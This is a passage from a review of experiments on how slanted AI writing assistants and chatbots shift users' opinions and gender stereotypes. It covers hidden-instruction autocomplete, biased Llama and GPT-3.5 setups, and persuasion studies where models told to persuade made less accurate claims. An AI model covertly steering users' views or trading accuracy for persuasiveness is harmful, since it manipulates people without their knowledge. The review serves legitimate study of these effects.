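Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment to see whether the same pattern held more widely. Because they reused the earlier data, this isn't a new replication. They sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when they counted only the words people had typed themselves.

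These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had started. Someone already writing about addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while those with the favourable assistant wrote more about connecting with others.

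The time people spent also fits the interviews. The assistant supplied about 31% of the text but saved only about 7.5% of the time. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per essay, but would have been visible for only 72 seconds if they had appeared after the same pauses in the group without an assistant. Bhat and colleagues conclude that people spent at least 37 extra seconds evaluating suggestions.

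None of this explains why people still held the opinion after they had finished writing. Williams-Ceci suggests that they may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from the text, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. If easier recall is the reason, the change in opinion would probably fade fairly quickly. Nobody has yet established which of these explanations apply.

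### Whether stereotypes pass from model to writer

Most research on gender stereotypes in language models measures only the text models write. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates in a supervised laboratory each wrote a career plan for a fictional student. Each received one of four short biographies, which described the student as either a man or a woman. Some wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions, and some used it with hidden instructions to recommend jobs typical of the student's gender.

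A program scored each essay by its share of "agentic" sentences, which describe independent or goal-directed behaviour. The gap in the table is the average share for men minus the average for women. The last column shows how often the recommended job was one in which more than 60% of US workers share the person's gender.

| Who wrote the essays | Agentic gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 0.117 | 45% |
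| Students with neutral model | 0.032 | 39% |
| Students with biased model | 0.242 | 71% |
| Neutral model alone | 0.019 | 35% |
| Biased model alone | 0.343 | 74% |

The biased model clearly affected the students' text. Compared with the neutral model, it widened the gap by 0.324 in its own essays and by 0.210 in the students' essays, so about two thirds of the difference carried over. Nearly all of the change was in the essays about women, which became less agentic.

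The comparison with students who wrote alone is less certain. Hossain and colleagues report a significantly larger gap with the biased model, but a rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations suggests that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 11 such studies. The difference in recommended jobs is stronger evidence. The researchers also suggest that a neutral model might reduce stereotyping, but the fall from 45% to 39% could easily be chance. Students using the neutral model still leaned toward male-dominated jobs, recommending them for about 60% of both men and women.

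None of the students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual. The researchers take this as a sign that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes", but they never measured what the students believed about women. A student could copy a recommendation into an essay about an invented person without changing their beliefs.

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested a much smaller kind of help, the single-word suggestions of a phone keyboard. They also chose the slant of the suggestions and measured only the text. In the published version (2026), 414 people each wrote seven short stories, with suggestions that followed a stereotype in some stories and went against it in others. The table shows the percentage of characters with a clear gender who broke the stereotype, calculated from the study's ratios.

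| Character who breaks the stereotype | No suggestions | Suggestions that follow it | Suggestions against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner is a woman | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President is a woman | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor is a woman | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Joe marries a man | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Sherry marries a woman | 15% | 11% | 41% |

Suggestions that went against the stereotype usually made a significant difference, while those that followed it did not. Stereotyped characters still remained more common in every case. Baumler and Daumé conclude that removing bias from a model is only partly effective, because people have biases of their own. That is fair, but a rise from 13% to 42% is a large effect for single-word suggestions that anyone could ignore.

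It may seem that people resist one kind of suggestion and not the other, but a simple model explains most of the difference. Suppose the finished stories mix the writers' habits with the suggestions, which have a weight of w:

share in stories = (1 − w) × share without suggestions + w × share suggested

For the detective's partner, suggestions of women raised the share of women from 13% to 42%, which gives a w of about one third. With suggestions of men only, the same weight predicts two thirds of 13%, or about 9%, which matches the study's result. For the other four characters, the formula's predictions are within about three percentage points of the results. Stereotyped suggestions probably did have an effect, but it could only be small because most writers were already following the stereotype. Only 74 participants wrote without suggestions, too few to detect a fall of a few points.

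Hossain and colleagues cite this study as showing that biased suggestions increase stereotypes, but its results do not establish that. The two studies' results may differ because of how much the writers' essays could change. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, essays about women could become much less agentic, and the model could supply whole paragraphs. Hossain and colleagues also mention an earlier German study that found no transfer, probably because its assistant had no measurable bias.

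An unbiased assistant will not produce unbiased text. In 2023, 26.3% of detectives in the United States were women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time.

Changing the text can also affect judgements in unwanted ways. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* describes an experiment on AI writing suggestions and workplace evaluations in which people were less likely to say they would enjoy working with a woman who showed traits such as assertiveness. So text that breaks a stereotype may not make readers or writers less prejudiced.

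### Chatbots with a political slant

Conversation gives a model more room to argue than autocomplete does. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to take a liberal or conservative position, and used a neutral version for comparison. They measured the opinions and decisions of 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, immediately after the participants chatted with the model.

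One task covered little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most people treated the chatbot as a search engine, and in 81% of first questions they asked what the topic was. Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative causes than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to those causes.

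In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and the chatbot commented on their plan. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
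| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes are not clearly different from those with the neutral model, but the general pattern is strong. But people were dividing an imaginary city's money after asking for advice, so a changed budget does not necessarily mean their political outlook changed.

About 54% of people with a slanted model recognised the slant, and their answers shifted about as much as everyone else's. The warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that awareness gives little protection, because the groups in this comparison were small and people were not randomly assigned to notice the slant. In a few comparisons, people who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend education about AI, but acknowledge that the finding is only a correlation.

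The neutral model also made people in both parties more favourable to causes that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law. This could be because the model leans liberal by default, or because people learned what the law does. A comparison group that didn't use a chatbot might have separated these explanations, but the study had none.

### Models told to persuade

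The largest experiments test how much models can change people's minds when that is the aim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

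The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points. In another comparison, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 10 points, 41% more than the roughly 7 points from reading a 200-word message it had written. Reading the message therefore had most of the effect of a conversation.

One month after talking to GPT-4o, people in this study still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions. That is a substantial change for a single short conversation, but the effect measured immediately was more than twice as large.

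Telling the models to offer facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. Information about the individual user added less than one point. When told to offer facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People may have responded to the amount of evidence without being able to check it.

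In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with that of people. They again told the models to persuade, and measured opinions straight after a text conversation. Participants in the comparison group chatted about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
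|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still had an advantage, which seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Models also affected behaviour, raising more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

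The autocomplete result looks surprisingly large next to these figures. Nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to close to 12 points out of 100, about as much as the effect of a whole conversation with a model trying to persuade. The topics, countries and scales differ, so this doesn't show that the two are equally effective. But people may be especially open to arguments they have helped to write. Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are influenced more by arguments they produce or develop themselves.

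### From the experiments to ordinary use

The table shows which kinds of opinion each study measured or, for the work on stereotypes, which kinds of bias.

| Origin of the slant | In the text | Straight afterwards | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default lean | Röttger and colleagues; Abdulhai and colleagues | Neutral model in Fisher and colleagues, without a group that had no chatbot | None of these studies |
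| Set by experimenters | Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues; Baumler and Daumé | Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues; Fisher and colleagues | None of these studies |
| Told to persuade | Does not apply | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025); Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |

Everyday use of an unaltered assistant falls in the top row, but the persistence figure comes from the bottom row, so we can't assume that effect sizes from one row apply to the other.

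One reason is the strength of the slant. Of the full sentences that Jakesch and colleagues' assistant suggested, 86% supported the intended side and 8% were balanced, so the intended side led by at least 80 percentage points. An ordinary model that favoured one side by 55 to 45 would have a lead of only 10 points. If the effect shrank in proportion, the share of people who said social media was good would rise by about 1.25 points, or one person in 80, instead of rising from 35% to 45%. Nobody has shown that the effect is proportional, but a slight lean probably has less influence than a nearly one-sided assistant.

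Ordinary models also tend to follow the user. The first version of Jakesch and colleagues' assistant stopped supporting its assigned opinion if the writer argued strongly for the other side. To prevent this, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, autocomplete might mostly help people develop the views they already have rather than move everyone in one direction.

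The researchers also chose the topic and required people to engage with it. In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants had to send at least three messages about subjects that many knew little about. Outside an experiment, users can ask about something else or stop reading. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a road toll may instead read a newspaper or argue with a neighbour, which can also change their mind. Most experiments compare a slanted model with no persuasion at all, so they don't measure how a chatbot's influence differs from that of the sources it replaces.

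People may use the same assistant for years, so small effects could build up. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments can't show whether repeated exposure makes the shift larger, and people might equally get used to a model's views and discount them. Naaman, who is worried about the scale of use, told Science News that changing the result of an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That number is plausible for a close race, but the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day, despite everything else people hear during the campaign, and change how they vote. The autocomplete experiments didn't test whether either would happen.
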